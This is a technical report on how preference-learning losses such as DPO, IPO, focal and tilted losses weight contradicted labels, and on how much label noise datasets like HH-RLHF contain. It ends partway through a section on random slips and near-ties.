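# When alignment training should emphasize its errors and when it should ignore them

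## What does it mean to emphasize or ignore an error?

Alignment training aims to make a language model behave as its developers and users intend. One of its main methods is preference learning, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks one as better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the marked one. Some of these judgments are wrong, so when the model's ranking differs from the annotator's, either the model or the annotator may be wrong. The training loss, the formula that scores the model's errors, determines how large a correction each disagreement produces. A loss emphasizes errors if the correction grows with the disagreement, and ignores them if it caps or withdraws the correction.

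*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reprints a pair of responses that shows the difficulty. The pair comes from HH-RLHF, a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. The prompt asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. One response declines to give it, the other reads "Sure, what's your question?", and the label marks the refusal as worse. A model that had already learned from other pairs to refuse requests for private addresses would rank the refusal higher, contradicting the label.

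If the model is wrong, it refuses too readily and a friendly question back would have served the user better, so training should push until the model ranks the pair as labeled. If the label is wrong, the same push teaches the model to go along with people who want a politician's home address, so training should leave the pair alone or push the opposite way. Kumar and colleagues take the second view, but they don't attribute the label to an accidental mistake. They argue that "rejected" in this dataset records lower helpfulness, not lower safety. The label may therefore be accurate about helpfulness but false about safety, so it only makes sense to call a label false relative to the judgment it was meant to record, which here is about safety.

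In the reverse case, the label favors the refusal, and the model is "abliterated", meaning that someone has modified a public model to remove its built-in tendency to refuse. This model ranks "Sure, what's your question?" higher, so it also contradicts its label, perhaps just as strongly, but this time the label is right. The loss receives a single number in each case, and that number can be the same in both.

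### From judgments to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response the annotator preferred. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers produced the HH-RLHF data by talking to a model and choosing between two replies at each turn. They chose the better reply in the helpfulness task, but the more harmful one in the red-teaming task, where they tried to provoke bad behavior. Training a harmless model on the red-teaming choices therefore requires reversing them first. Software can also supply labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes safety data that pairs a safe response with an unsafe one on harmful prompts, and an ordinary answer with a needless refusal on harmless prompts. An automatic classifier checks which responses are safe.

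To learn from such pairs, most methods assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the gap between two scores sets how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. A gap of 0 between two scores gives each option a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scored option an 88% chance, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. The model assumes that people's preferences fit this pattern, and they may not. If a majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan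 and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what training recovers when the assumption fails.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers fit it by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, which makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of short video clips, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text. For language models, reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high reward, minus a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for diverging from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

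Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model π gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

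r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can practically compute Z(x), which sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses of a pair and drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit reward of a response, β log(π/π_ref): a constant times the log of how much more likely the response has become since training began. The margin m of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss is

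loss = −log σ(m).

The margin is positive when the model ranks the pair as labeled and negative when it contradicts the label. A reward model also has a margin, r(chosen) − r(rejected), and is trained with the same loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can therefore treat both models as binary classifiers that predict which of two responses won, and apply tools from earlier research on classifiers trained on bad labels.

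### One margin, worked out

Take the senator pair with β = 0.1, the value Kumar and colleagues use. The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Log-probability, starting model | Log-probability, trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, what's your question?" (chosen) | −12 | −18 | −6 | −0.6 |
| The refusal (rejected) | −23 | −9 | +14 | +1.4 |

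The margin is −0.6 − 1.4 = −2.0. Under Bradley-Terry, the model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(−2), about 12%, so the loss is −log 0.12, about 2.1. If the label were reversed, the margin would be +2.0 and the loss about 0.13.

The loss itself matters less here than its slope, because training moves the model along the gradient. For DPO the gradient on one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

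The term in brackets sets the direction of the update, which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight, which scales the update according to the pair's margin m. The senator pair's weight is 0.88 at m = −2, about seven times the 0.12 it would have at m = +2, where the model would agree with its label. Other losses replace σ(−m) with a different function of m. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write the losses for a family of methods as f(m), and the gradient weight for each is the steepness of f at the pair's margin.

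Rafailov and colleagues annotate the factor σ(−m) in their gradient formula with the words "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". That is accurate if the label is right. But the factor measures how much the implicit reward disagrees with the label, so it is just as large when the reward estimate is correct and the label is wrong.

Before the first step of DPO training, the trained model and the starting model are identical, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero, whatever the starting model would have said when prompted. A pair's margin becomes negative only after training on other pairs moves the model against its label. In the example, the model came to contradict the senator label because it had learned from other pairs to refuse. A strongly negative margin is therefore evidence that a label fits badly with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. The label may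 be false, or the model may have learned the wrong general lesson and this pair is the exception that would correct it.

### Wrong, nearly equal, or mislabeled

Three conditions get mixed up in discussions of difficult preference data. They concern different things: the model, the two responses, and the record.

A model may rank a correctly labeled pair the wrong way round, in which case it has something to learn from the label. Bai and colleagues give a clear example, a pair written by people to test reward models. The question is how US presidential elections work. In one response the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The other is a confident, fluent explanation with errors, including the wrong number of electors. The label favors the honest response, but the reward models strongly prefer the other. In this report, a hard example is a pair that the model ranks wrongly or learns late.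 A pair that is hard for one model may not be hard for another, or for the same model later in training.

The two responses may also be nearly equal in quality. Ziegler and colleagues note that similar outputs often have no unambiguous right answer, so even careful labelers who share an understanding of the task will disagree. A label on such a pair carries little information, but the DPO gradient weight doesn't reflect this. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates this with two pairs whose true rewards are known. In one, the better response's reward is 10 points higher, and the model gives the correct order about a 50% chance. In the other, the gap is negligible, but the model gives the correct order only an 8% chance. The logistic loss gives the pair with the negligible gap a weight of 0.92 and the pair with the 10-point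 gap a weight of 0.50.

Other pairs are mislabeled, meaning that the recorded label is the reverse of the judgment it was meant to record. The noise rate, written ε, is the fraction of labels reversed. An annotator who honestly picks the slightly worse of two close responses has not mislabeled anything by this definition. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for such choices, and their predicted probability falls toward zero as the reward gap grows, whereas reversals can occur however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the comparison. This caps predicted agreement at 95%, even for a gap of 10, where plain Bradley-Terry gives 99.995%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, has separate settings for how random its simulated annotators' choices are when rewards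 are close and for the probability ε that a finished label is flipped. Im and Li's definitions make the same distinction between "uncertain" and "mislabeled" data.

The terms used in the literature don't always reflect these differences. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) calls a pair difficult when the scores of its two responses are close. Kumar and colleagues call a pair difficult when the untrained model's own answer is closer in meaning to the unsafe response than to the safe one, as measured by a separate program. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, come closest to the distinction drawn here. They treat each pair as clean, flipped or tied, and respectively reinforce the label, reverse it, or discourage a strong preference either way. But they also count a pair as tied when the model's current margin offers too little evidence, and a margin near zero can mean either that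 the responses are equally good or only that the model hasn't learned to tell them apart yet.

The conditions can also overlap, which causes a problem when the model agrees with a false label. If the model makes the same mistake as the annotator, the margin is positive and the loss is small, so a rule based only on disagreements between the model and the label will not find the error.

### What the choice depends on

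Which features of the feedback, then, should decide how hard training pushes on disagreements? The noise rate is the obvious candidate, and a small calculation shows how much it can matter. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, model a recorded label as passing on the annotator's true preference with some probability and its opposite otherwise. Let the chance of the opposite be ε for every pair, and suppose for the moment that the model's margins equal the true reward gaps. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a label with margin m is reversed is

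ε σ(−m) / [ε σ(−m) + (1 − ε) σ(m)].

For the senator pair, at m = −2, the probability that the label is reversed is 7% if 1% of the dataset's labels are reversed, 45% if 10% are, and 76% if 30% are. The label is therefore probably right in the first dataset and probably wrong in the third, even though the model disagrees with it equally in both.

However, this result depends heavily on the supposition that the model's margins are correct. If they were already correct, there would be no need to train the model, and they can be badly off early in training or on unusual kinds of prompts. The formula also treats errors as equally likely on every pair. Real errors may cluster, and the model can then learn them as if they were the rule. For example, if most of the refusals in a dataset are labeled "worse" because annotators were judging helpfulness, a model trained on it will learn to rank refusals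 low. It will then disagree with the few pairs in which someone correctly marked a refusal as better, so discounting disagreements would remove the good labels.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, and the size of the difference depends on the prompt. Training on a false label about which of two poems is livelier does little harm, but discarding a correct label on a rare and dangerous request may remove the only example that would have taught the model to refuse.

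## How much weight does each loss give to an error?

DPO multiplies each pair's update by σ(−m), but preference learning doesn't require this factor. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) takes losses from binary classification, writes each as a function f(m) of the margin, and uses it to fine-tune a language model. Each loss's gradient weight is its downward slope, −f′(m).

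AdaBoost, a classification algorithm from 1995, minimizes the exponential loss, e^(−m). The slope of this loss is −e^(−m), so its weight is e^(−m). Each further unit of disagreement multiplies the weight by about 2.7, so the weight has no upper limit.

DPO's logistic loss, −log σ(m), equals log(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope is −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), or −σ(−m). When m is very negative, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the slope approaches −1. The logarithm turns exponential growth into nearly linear growth, so the slope stays almost constant as m falls further.

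Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a rival to DPO, uses a squared loss, which Tang and colleagues write as (m − 1)². Its weight is 2(1 − m), which grows in proportion to the distance from a target margin of 1. The target is meant to prevent overconfidence. DPO's weight never quite reaches zero, so DPO keeps raising the margins of pairs that the model already ranks as labeled, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the worry that the model may end up giving one response with near certainty. IPO's weight turns negative above the target and pulls the margin back. The target is the same for every pair, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that this pushes nearly equal responses too far apart and holds clearly unequal ones too close together. IPO's weight also grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative, so IPO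 gives more relative weight to strong contradictions than DPO does.

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) studies a much simpler loss, 1 − m. The paper calls it "unhinged" because it is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), without the bend where that loss goes flat. Its weight is 1 for every value of m.

The sigmoid loss is σ(−m), the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the label, and its weight is σ(m)σ(−m). The Savage loss is the square of that probability, with weight 2σ(m)σ(−m)². Both losses level off when the model is badly wrong, so their weights fall back toward zero.

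| Loss | Gradient weight | m = 2 | m = 0 | m = −2 | m = −4 | Weight at −4 relative to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (AdaBoost) | e^(−m) | 0.14 | 1 | 7.4 | 55 | 55 |
| Squared (IPO) | 2(1 − m) | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Logistic (DPO) | σ(−m) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Unhinged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Savage | 2σ(m)σ(−m)² | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid | σ(m)σ(−m) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

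Comparing the rows at a single margin can mislead, because multiplying a whole loss by ten has much the same effect as a tenfold larger learning rate. The last column avoids this by comparing each loss's own weights at two margins. Moving from indifference to strong disagreement multiplies AdaBoost's weight by 55 and DPO's by 2. DPO emphasizes errors because its weight keeps rising as the margin falls, but it does so far more mildly than AdaBoost, and most of the rise occurs by m = −2.

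Suppose a batch has 99 pairs at m = 2 and one at m = −4, where the model disagrees with the label. If all pairs were weighted equally, that one would receive 1% of the gradient weight. It receives 80% under the exponential loss, 8% under DPO, and 0.2% under the sigmoid loss.

### Convex, symmetric, or neither

The table splits at the unhinged loss because of convexity. A loss is convex if its curve never bends downward, so its weight can only rise or stay level as the margin becomes more negative. A redescending loss therefore can't be convex. (Tang and colleagues include the Savage loss in a family they present as convex, but its weight peaks near m = −0.7 and then falls, so it isn't convex.) In simple models, convexity rules out low points that aren't the lowest, where training can get stuck. A neural network's loss surface is complicated whichever loss is used, so a developer who fine-tunes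 one gives up less by choosing a redescending loss.

A loss is symmetric if f(m) + f(−m) is the same for every m. For the unhinged loss, (1 − m) + (1 + m) = 2, and for the sigmoid loss, σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1. Differentiating shows that a symmetric loss must give the same weight at m and −m. The sigmoid loss, for example, gives 0.10 at both 2 and −2, so reversing a label reverses the direction of the push but leaves its size unchanged. The noise guarantees for these losses depend on this property. If the loss is also convex, its weight never falls as m decreases, so the weight can be equal at m and −m only if it is constant. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, up to scaling and shifting, the unhinged loss is the only convex loss that is symmetric.

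A constant weight, however, means that the unhinged loss has no minimum. Pairs that the model learned to rank correctly long ago still affect training as much as any others, so van Rooyen and colleagues have to limit how large the scores can get. Language models have a similar problem. Rafailov and colleagues tried the DPO update without its factor σ(−m), which leaves exactly the unhinged update, and found that it could make the model degenerate. So σ(−m) also reduces the weight on pairs the model has already learned, and a developer who wants less emphasis on errors can't simply delete it.

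### How much the shape matters depends on the margins

Every margin in DPO starts at zero, and the losses weight pairs differently only as the margins spread out. How far they spread depends partly on β. The senator pair has a margin of −2 at β = 0.1, but the same log-probabilities give a margin of −0.2 at β = 0.01. The pair's weight is then 0.55, and it would be 0.45 with the label reversed. At this β, DPO behaves almost like the unhinged loss until the model has moved far from where it started.

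Tang and colleagues compared these losses on a summarization task with human preference labels. They trained models with the logistic, squared, hinge, exponential and Savage losses, among others, over a range of β, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the summaries. Each loss reached about the same peak quality at about the same distance from the starting model, but the peak came at a β of around 1 for the squared loss and around 10 for most of the others.

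If many pairs had m = −4, I would expect a loss that gives them weight 55 to produce different results from one that gives them weight 0.03. Most likely, few pairs had that value, or tuning β kept them from reaching it.

 Tang and colleagues also didn't vary the noise rate, so their result says little about what happens when many labels are wrong.

### How AdaBoost reweights its examples

AdaBoost lets the weight on an error build up over time without limit. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) introduces the method with the example of a spam filter. A rule such as "if the email contains 'buy now', call it spam" is better than guessing but misses most spam. Boosting repeatedly looks for a new rule that does well where the earlier ones failed, and combines these weak rules into a strong one.

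Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, give the procedure:

1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Find a weak rule that does well on the weighted examples, and let q be the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give the rule a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − q)/q), so that more accurate rules count for more.
4. Multiply the weight of each example the rule got wrong by e^α and of each example it got right by e^(−α), then rescale so that the weights add up to 1.
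5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, classify new examples by the weighted vote of all the rules.

If ten emails each have a weight of 0.1 and the first rule gets three of them wrong, then q = 0.3 and α = 0.42. After rescaling, the three missed emails weigh 0.167 each and the other seven weigh 0.071 each. The missed emails now hold exactly half the total weight, so the first rule would do no better than chance on the reweighted data, and the next rule must differ from it to do better.

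Because each round multiplies the weights, differences between examples compound. If ten rules in a row each have q = 0.3, an email that all ten get wrong ends up with about 4,800 times the weight of one that all ten get right. After any number of rounds, an example's weight is proportional to e^(−m), where m is the weighted vote for its recorded label minus the weighted vote against it. The gradient of the exponential loss weights examples in the same proportions.

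Schapire also describes a version of boosting that he developed with Michael Collins and Yoram Singer, which minimizes the logistic loss instead of the exponential loss. The only change is that each weight is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This equals σ(−m), the DPO weight, so DPO weights its pairs as this milder form of boosting weights its examples. With suitable constants, the two losses agree to second order near m = 0, but they diverge on examples that the model gets badly wrong.

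### Focal loss and its reversal

A loss can also emphasize errors by taking weight away from everything else. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach to training networks that find objects in photographs. The detector checks around 100,000 locations in each image, and nearly all are background that it recognizes easily. Each easy location adds only a little loss, but together they outweigh the loss from the few locations that contain an object.

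The focal loss multiplies the logistic loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p = σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the recorded label and γ is a setting, usually 2:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p.

With γ = 2, a location that the network gets right with p = 0.9 has its loss cut a hundredfold. A misclassified location has its loss cut at most fourfold. Differentiating gives the gradient weight,

(1 − p)^γ · [(1 − p) − γ p log p],

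which is 0.005 at m = 2, 0.30 at m = 0, 1.08 at m = −2 and 1.09 at m = −4. For very negative margins it settles at 1, the same ceiling as DPO's. So the focal loss is bounded, and it hardly distinguishes an error at −2 from one at −4. But in the batch with 99 pairs at m = 2 and one at m = −4, the contradicted pair would receive 69% of the weight, closer to AdaBoost's 80% than to DPO's 8%. A ceiling on the weight of one example doesn't keep that example from dominating if the weights of all the others shrink.

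Lin and colleagues point out that the focal loss gives less weight to examples with small errors, the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors on the assumption that they are outliers. Their choice makes sense for a detector whose main problem is too many easy background locations. It would make less sense if a large share of the hard locations were mislabeled.

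Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, turn the idea around for preference data. They wanted to spend less of training on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, because earlier work had found that DPO rarely manages to correct them. They replace (1 − p)^γ with p^γ, which shrinks the loss when the model gives the label a low probability:

loss = −p^γ log p, with gradient weight p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p).

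The weight in Liu and colleagues' formula is less symmetrical than the bell-shaped curve they describe, which is highest for margins close to zero. At the value they use, γ = 0.05, the weight is 0.12 at m = 2, 0.47 at m = 0, 0.71 at m = −2 and 0.64 at m = −4, with its peak near m = −2.2. It declines slowly at more negative margins, to 0.30 at m = −10, and crosses zero near m = −20. Beyond that point, the update would push the model further from the label.

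At this setting, FocalPO is therefore only barely a redescending loss. It gives a pair at m = −2 six times the weight of a pair at m = 2, compared with 7.4 times under DPO, so training still concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The higher benchmark scores that Liu and colleagues report, whatever their cause, came with only a modest change in weighting. The change is drastic at larger values of γ. At γ = 1, the weight already reaches zero at m = −0.54.

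### Capped influence in robust statistics

Statisticians faced the same choice long before language models existed. Suppose four instruments measure a length and give 9, 10, 11 and 100. The average is 32.5, which isn't close to any of the readings. The average minimizes the sum of squared errors, so each reading pulls on it in proportion to its distance from it, as in IPO's squared loss. If the last reading were 1,000, the average would be 257.5.

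In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a loss that is squared for small errors and linear for large ones. A reading's influence grows with its distance from the estimate up to a cutoff, then stays constant. With a cutoff of 2, Huber's estimate for the four readings is 10.67, and it stays 10.67 if the 100 becomes 1,000, so the faulty reading still affects the estimate, but only by a limited amount. The weight in DPO's logistic loss also levels off for large errors instead of growing.

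Over the following decade, Frank Hampel developed the influence function, which measures how fast an estimate moves as a small fraction of the data shifts to a given value. As that value moves away from the rest of the data, its influence on the average grows without limit, while its influence on Huber's estimate levels off. With a redescending estimator, such as John Tukey's biweight, the influence falls back to zero, so a reading far enough away has no effect. On the four readings, the biweight with a cutoff of 5 gives 10, the same result as it would give without the 100.

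However, it gives 10 only if the calculation starts in the right place. If it starts at 100, the other three readings are more than 5 away, so they get no weight and the estimate stays at 100. A redescending loss weights data by their distance from the current estimate, so a wrong estimate can exclude the data that would correct it. Preference training starts from a neutral point, with every margin at zero, but the same problem arises once the model has learned something wrong from other pairs. Freund's later boosting algorithm, BrownBoost, makes a similar tradeoff. It stops fitting examples that successive rules keep getting wrong, which works if those examples are mostly noise.

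A pair's gradient weight is only one part of its influence on the finished model. The weight multiplies the difference between two gradients, and that difference can be large even when the weight is small. The pair's influence also depends on how strongly the rest of the data constrain the model. Capping the weight therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on the pair's influence. Hölder-DPO, a variant of DPO, aims for a redescending influence function, which is a stronger property than a redescending weight.

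### A single dial from suppression to emphasis

The losses so far look like separate inventions, but one formula connects the most important of them. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the ordinary average of the losses with

(1/t) log[ mean of e^(t · loss) ].

The formula approaches the ordinary average loss as the tilt, t, approaches zero, the largest loss in the data as t goes to infinity, and the smallest as t goes to minus infinity. The gradient multiplies each example's usual contribution by a factor proportional to e^(t · loss), so a positive tilt gives high-loss examples more weight and a negative tilt gives them less.

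Three preference pairs with margins of 2, 0 and −2 have DPO losses of 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. With t = 1, the extra factors are e^0.13 = 1.14, e^0.69 = 2 and e^2.13 = 8.39. Multiplying each factor by the pair's DPO weight (0.12, 0.50 and 0.88) gives 0.14, 1 and 7.4, and dividing these by their sum gives each pair's share of the total weight. The same steps with t = −1 and t = 0 give the rest of the table.

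| Tilt | Tilted loss | Share of pair at m = 2 | Share of pair at m = 0 | Share of pair at m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = −1 | 0.69 | 22.8% | 54.3% | 22.8% |
| t = 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.98 | 7.9% | 33.3% | 58.7% |
| t = 1 | 1.35 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |

At t = 1, the products are 0.14, 1 and 7.4, which are AdaBoost's weights. They match because the DPO loss is −log σ(m), so e raised to that loss is 1/σ(m), which equals 1 + e^(−m). Minimizing the tilted DPO loss at t = 1 is therefore the same as minimizing the average exponential loss, which is AdaBoost's loss. At t = −1, the exponential becomes σ(m), so minimizing the tilted loss means maximizing the average of σ(m), which is the same as minimizing the average sigmoid loss.

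For any tilt t in between, the weight on a pair is proportional to σ(−m)σ(m)^(−t). As the margin m falls, this weight grows without limit for any positive t and eventually returns toward zero for any negative t. Ordinary DPO is the boundary case, t = 0. In practice, a small tilt makes a small difference at the margins that matter. For example, at m = −4, increasing t from 0 to 0.1 raises the weight from 0.98 to about 1.47.

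Turning the dial up has a price that Li and colleagues can state precisely for simple models. As t rises above zero, the worst loss in the data never gets larger and the average loss never gets smaller. A developer buys better performance on the worst cases with worse performance overall. (The same formula also works on groups of examples, which matters when the worst cases belong to a recognizable kind.)

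Giving outliers less weight can help a great deal when they are faulty. Li and colleagues predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing a fraction of the training values with random numbers. With 20% of the values corrupted, the error on clean test data was 1.87 for ordinary least squares, 1.16 for Huber's loss and 1.08 for a loss with a tilt of −2. With 40% corrupted, the errors were 2.83, 1.78 and 1.10. At 80%, Huber's loss did no better than least squares, with an error of 4.74, while the tilted loss had an error of 1.68. Huber's loss caps the pull of each bad value, which was nearly enough when there were few of them. As their number grew, the capped pulls added up, and only the tilted loss, which withdraws the pull, stayed close to the clean answer. But Li and colleagues note that their outliers were random and had no structure, which is why a method could find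 the pattern in the clean data even when most of the values were corrupt.

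## What kinds of error does human feedback contain?

Wrong preference labels can be random, like the outliers in Li and colleagues' chemistry data. They can also err in the same direction, for example if most annotators mistake confidence for accuracy. A method that looks for the pattern in the bulk of the data will then treat that mistake as the pattern. A developer needs to know both how many labels are wrong and what the wrong ones have in common. The literature reports many rates, but most are rates of disagreement, which isn't the same as error.

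### Where the 25% figure comes from

Im and Li write that popular datasets such as HH-RLHF contain more than 25% noise. They cite two studies, which reached about the same number using quite different methods.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on the whole disagreed with those labels even after training on them. Nobody checked each of those labels by hand, so some of them may be correct.

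A result like this could arise in a dataset with no mislabeled pairs. Suppose the better response in every pair has a reward 1.1 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, honest annotators choose it 75% of the time, so a reward model that had learned the true rewards exactly would contradict 25% of the labels.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence of errors than the 25% figure. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, label a separate validation set and compared its choices with the recorded labels. The two matched on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, on 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and on 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. They also grouped the training data into tenths by margin and trained new reward models on each tenth separately. Models trained on the two lowest-margin tenths did worse than guessing on the validation pairs, and reversing the labels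 in those tenths improved them. So HH-RLHF contains many labels that run against its general pattern. It is less clear that those labels are false, because GPT-4 and the reward models may both favor qualities that the annotators did not.

In one of the pairs with a very high margin, the user asks for the singer Demi Lovato's home address. The label favors the refusal, and the average margin is 9.16. The senator pair, from the same dataset, has nearly the same request but the opposite label, so a model trained on both can hardly agree with both labels.

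For the other study behind the figure, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three people from their own lab relabel 160 HH-RLHF pairs, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. By majority vote, the three preferred the rejected response in 25% of the pairs. In another 25% they chose "both are bad", an option the original annotators didn't have. With only 160 pairs, sampling error alone gives the 25% figure a range of about 18% to 32%. The relabelers also agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

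Some of the contradicted labels are plainly mistakes. In one pair, the user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The chosen response keeps talking about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. But among the pairs on which the relabelers disagreed with each other, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% to plain mislabeling, compared with 37% to different thresholds (such as how harmful is too harmful), 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. They don't give this breakdown for the 25% of pairs where the majority overruled the recorded label, so the share of true reversals among them is unknown.

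It can be estimated indirectly by flipping disputed labels and training on the result. Flipping should help if a disputed label is a reversed judgment, but if the label reflects a real difference of opinion, flipping only replaces one contested label with another. Yeh and Li (2025) tried this in *Clean First, Align Later*, which tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One method used six public reward models and flagged every pair in which more than half of them scored the rejected response higher. Yeh and Li then removed or flipped the flagged pairs, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, and scored its answers with another reward model.

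| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Flipping labels helped only on HH-RLHF, which fits Wang and colleagues' result and suggests that many of this dataset's labels are truly reversed. On the other three datasets, flipping was worse than leaving the labels alone. These scores may be unstable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removing only the pairs that all six models rejected lowered the score to 3.27, and it's hard to see why that would hurt so much when removing a larger set that includes those pairs helps.

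### Where the 20 to 40% figure comes from

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) state in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used in alignment are noisy. They support this with a table of rates from earlier papers. In most of its rows, "noise" is how often AI judges or reward models differ from human labels. Only one row concerns human annotators, and it gives a range of 19 to 37%, which they describe as the noise in crowdworkers' preferences.

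That row comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues instead measured how often labelers agreed. They recruited 58 people to compare chatbot answers. Most were graduate students, and Zheng and colleagues class them as experts, more skilled than average crowdworkers. Two labelers agreed on 81% of votes when both picked a winner, and on 63% when ties also counted. Subtracting from 100 gives exactly 19 and 37. The 19% is how often two experts picked different winners when both picked one. The 37% also includes cases where one expert saw a tie and the other had a slight preference.

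Recent AI judges disagree somewhat less, at least on narrower questions. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave the same verdict on 81.5% of 454 criteria for judging answers to health questions. The models may still share biases, so a unanimous verdict can be wrong.

| Who differed from whom | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reward models, on average, from the HH-RLHF labels they trained on | about 25% | Wang and colleagues |
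| The majority of three researchers from 160 HH-RLHF labels | 25% | Yeh and colleagues |
| Anthropic's researchers from its crowdworkers | about 37% | cited by Wang and colleagues |
| One OpenAI labeler from another | about 27% | cited by Wang and colleagues |
| One expert from another, without and with ties | 19% and 37% | Zheng and colleagues |
| One AI judge from another, on criteria for health answers | 9 to 16% | *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* |

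None of these is the noise rate ε. Getting from disagreement to error takes a strong assumption. Suppose every pair has a right answer, each labeler misses it with probability e, and the labelers' mistakes are independent. Two labelers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

The experts' 81% agreement gives an error rate e of 11%, the OpenAI labelers' 73% agreement gives 16%, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers gives 25%. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%, the full rate of disagreement.

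The assumption can fail in either direction. Labelers who believe the same confident falsehood will agree with each other, which hides the error, while labelers with different tastes can disagree without either being wrong. Zheng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from mistakes rather than taste. When a labeler's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the labeler GPT-4's judgment. Labelers found it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their choice in only 34%. Some of those choices were presumably slips, but in other cases GPT-4's judgment may simply have been persuasive.

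### Random slips and near-ties

Im and Li define two kinds of noisy dataset. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both with one quantity, η, the probability that the recorded label reverses the true ordering. Here, Δ denotes the true reward of the better response minus that of the worse one.

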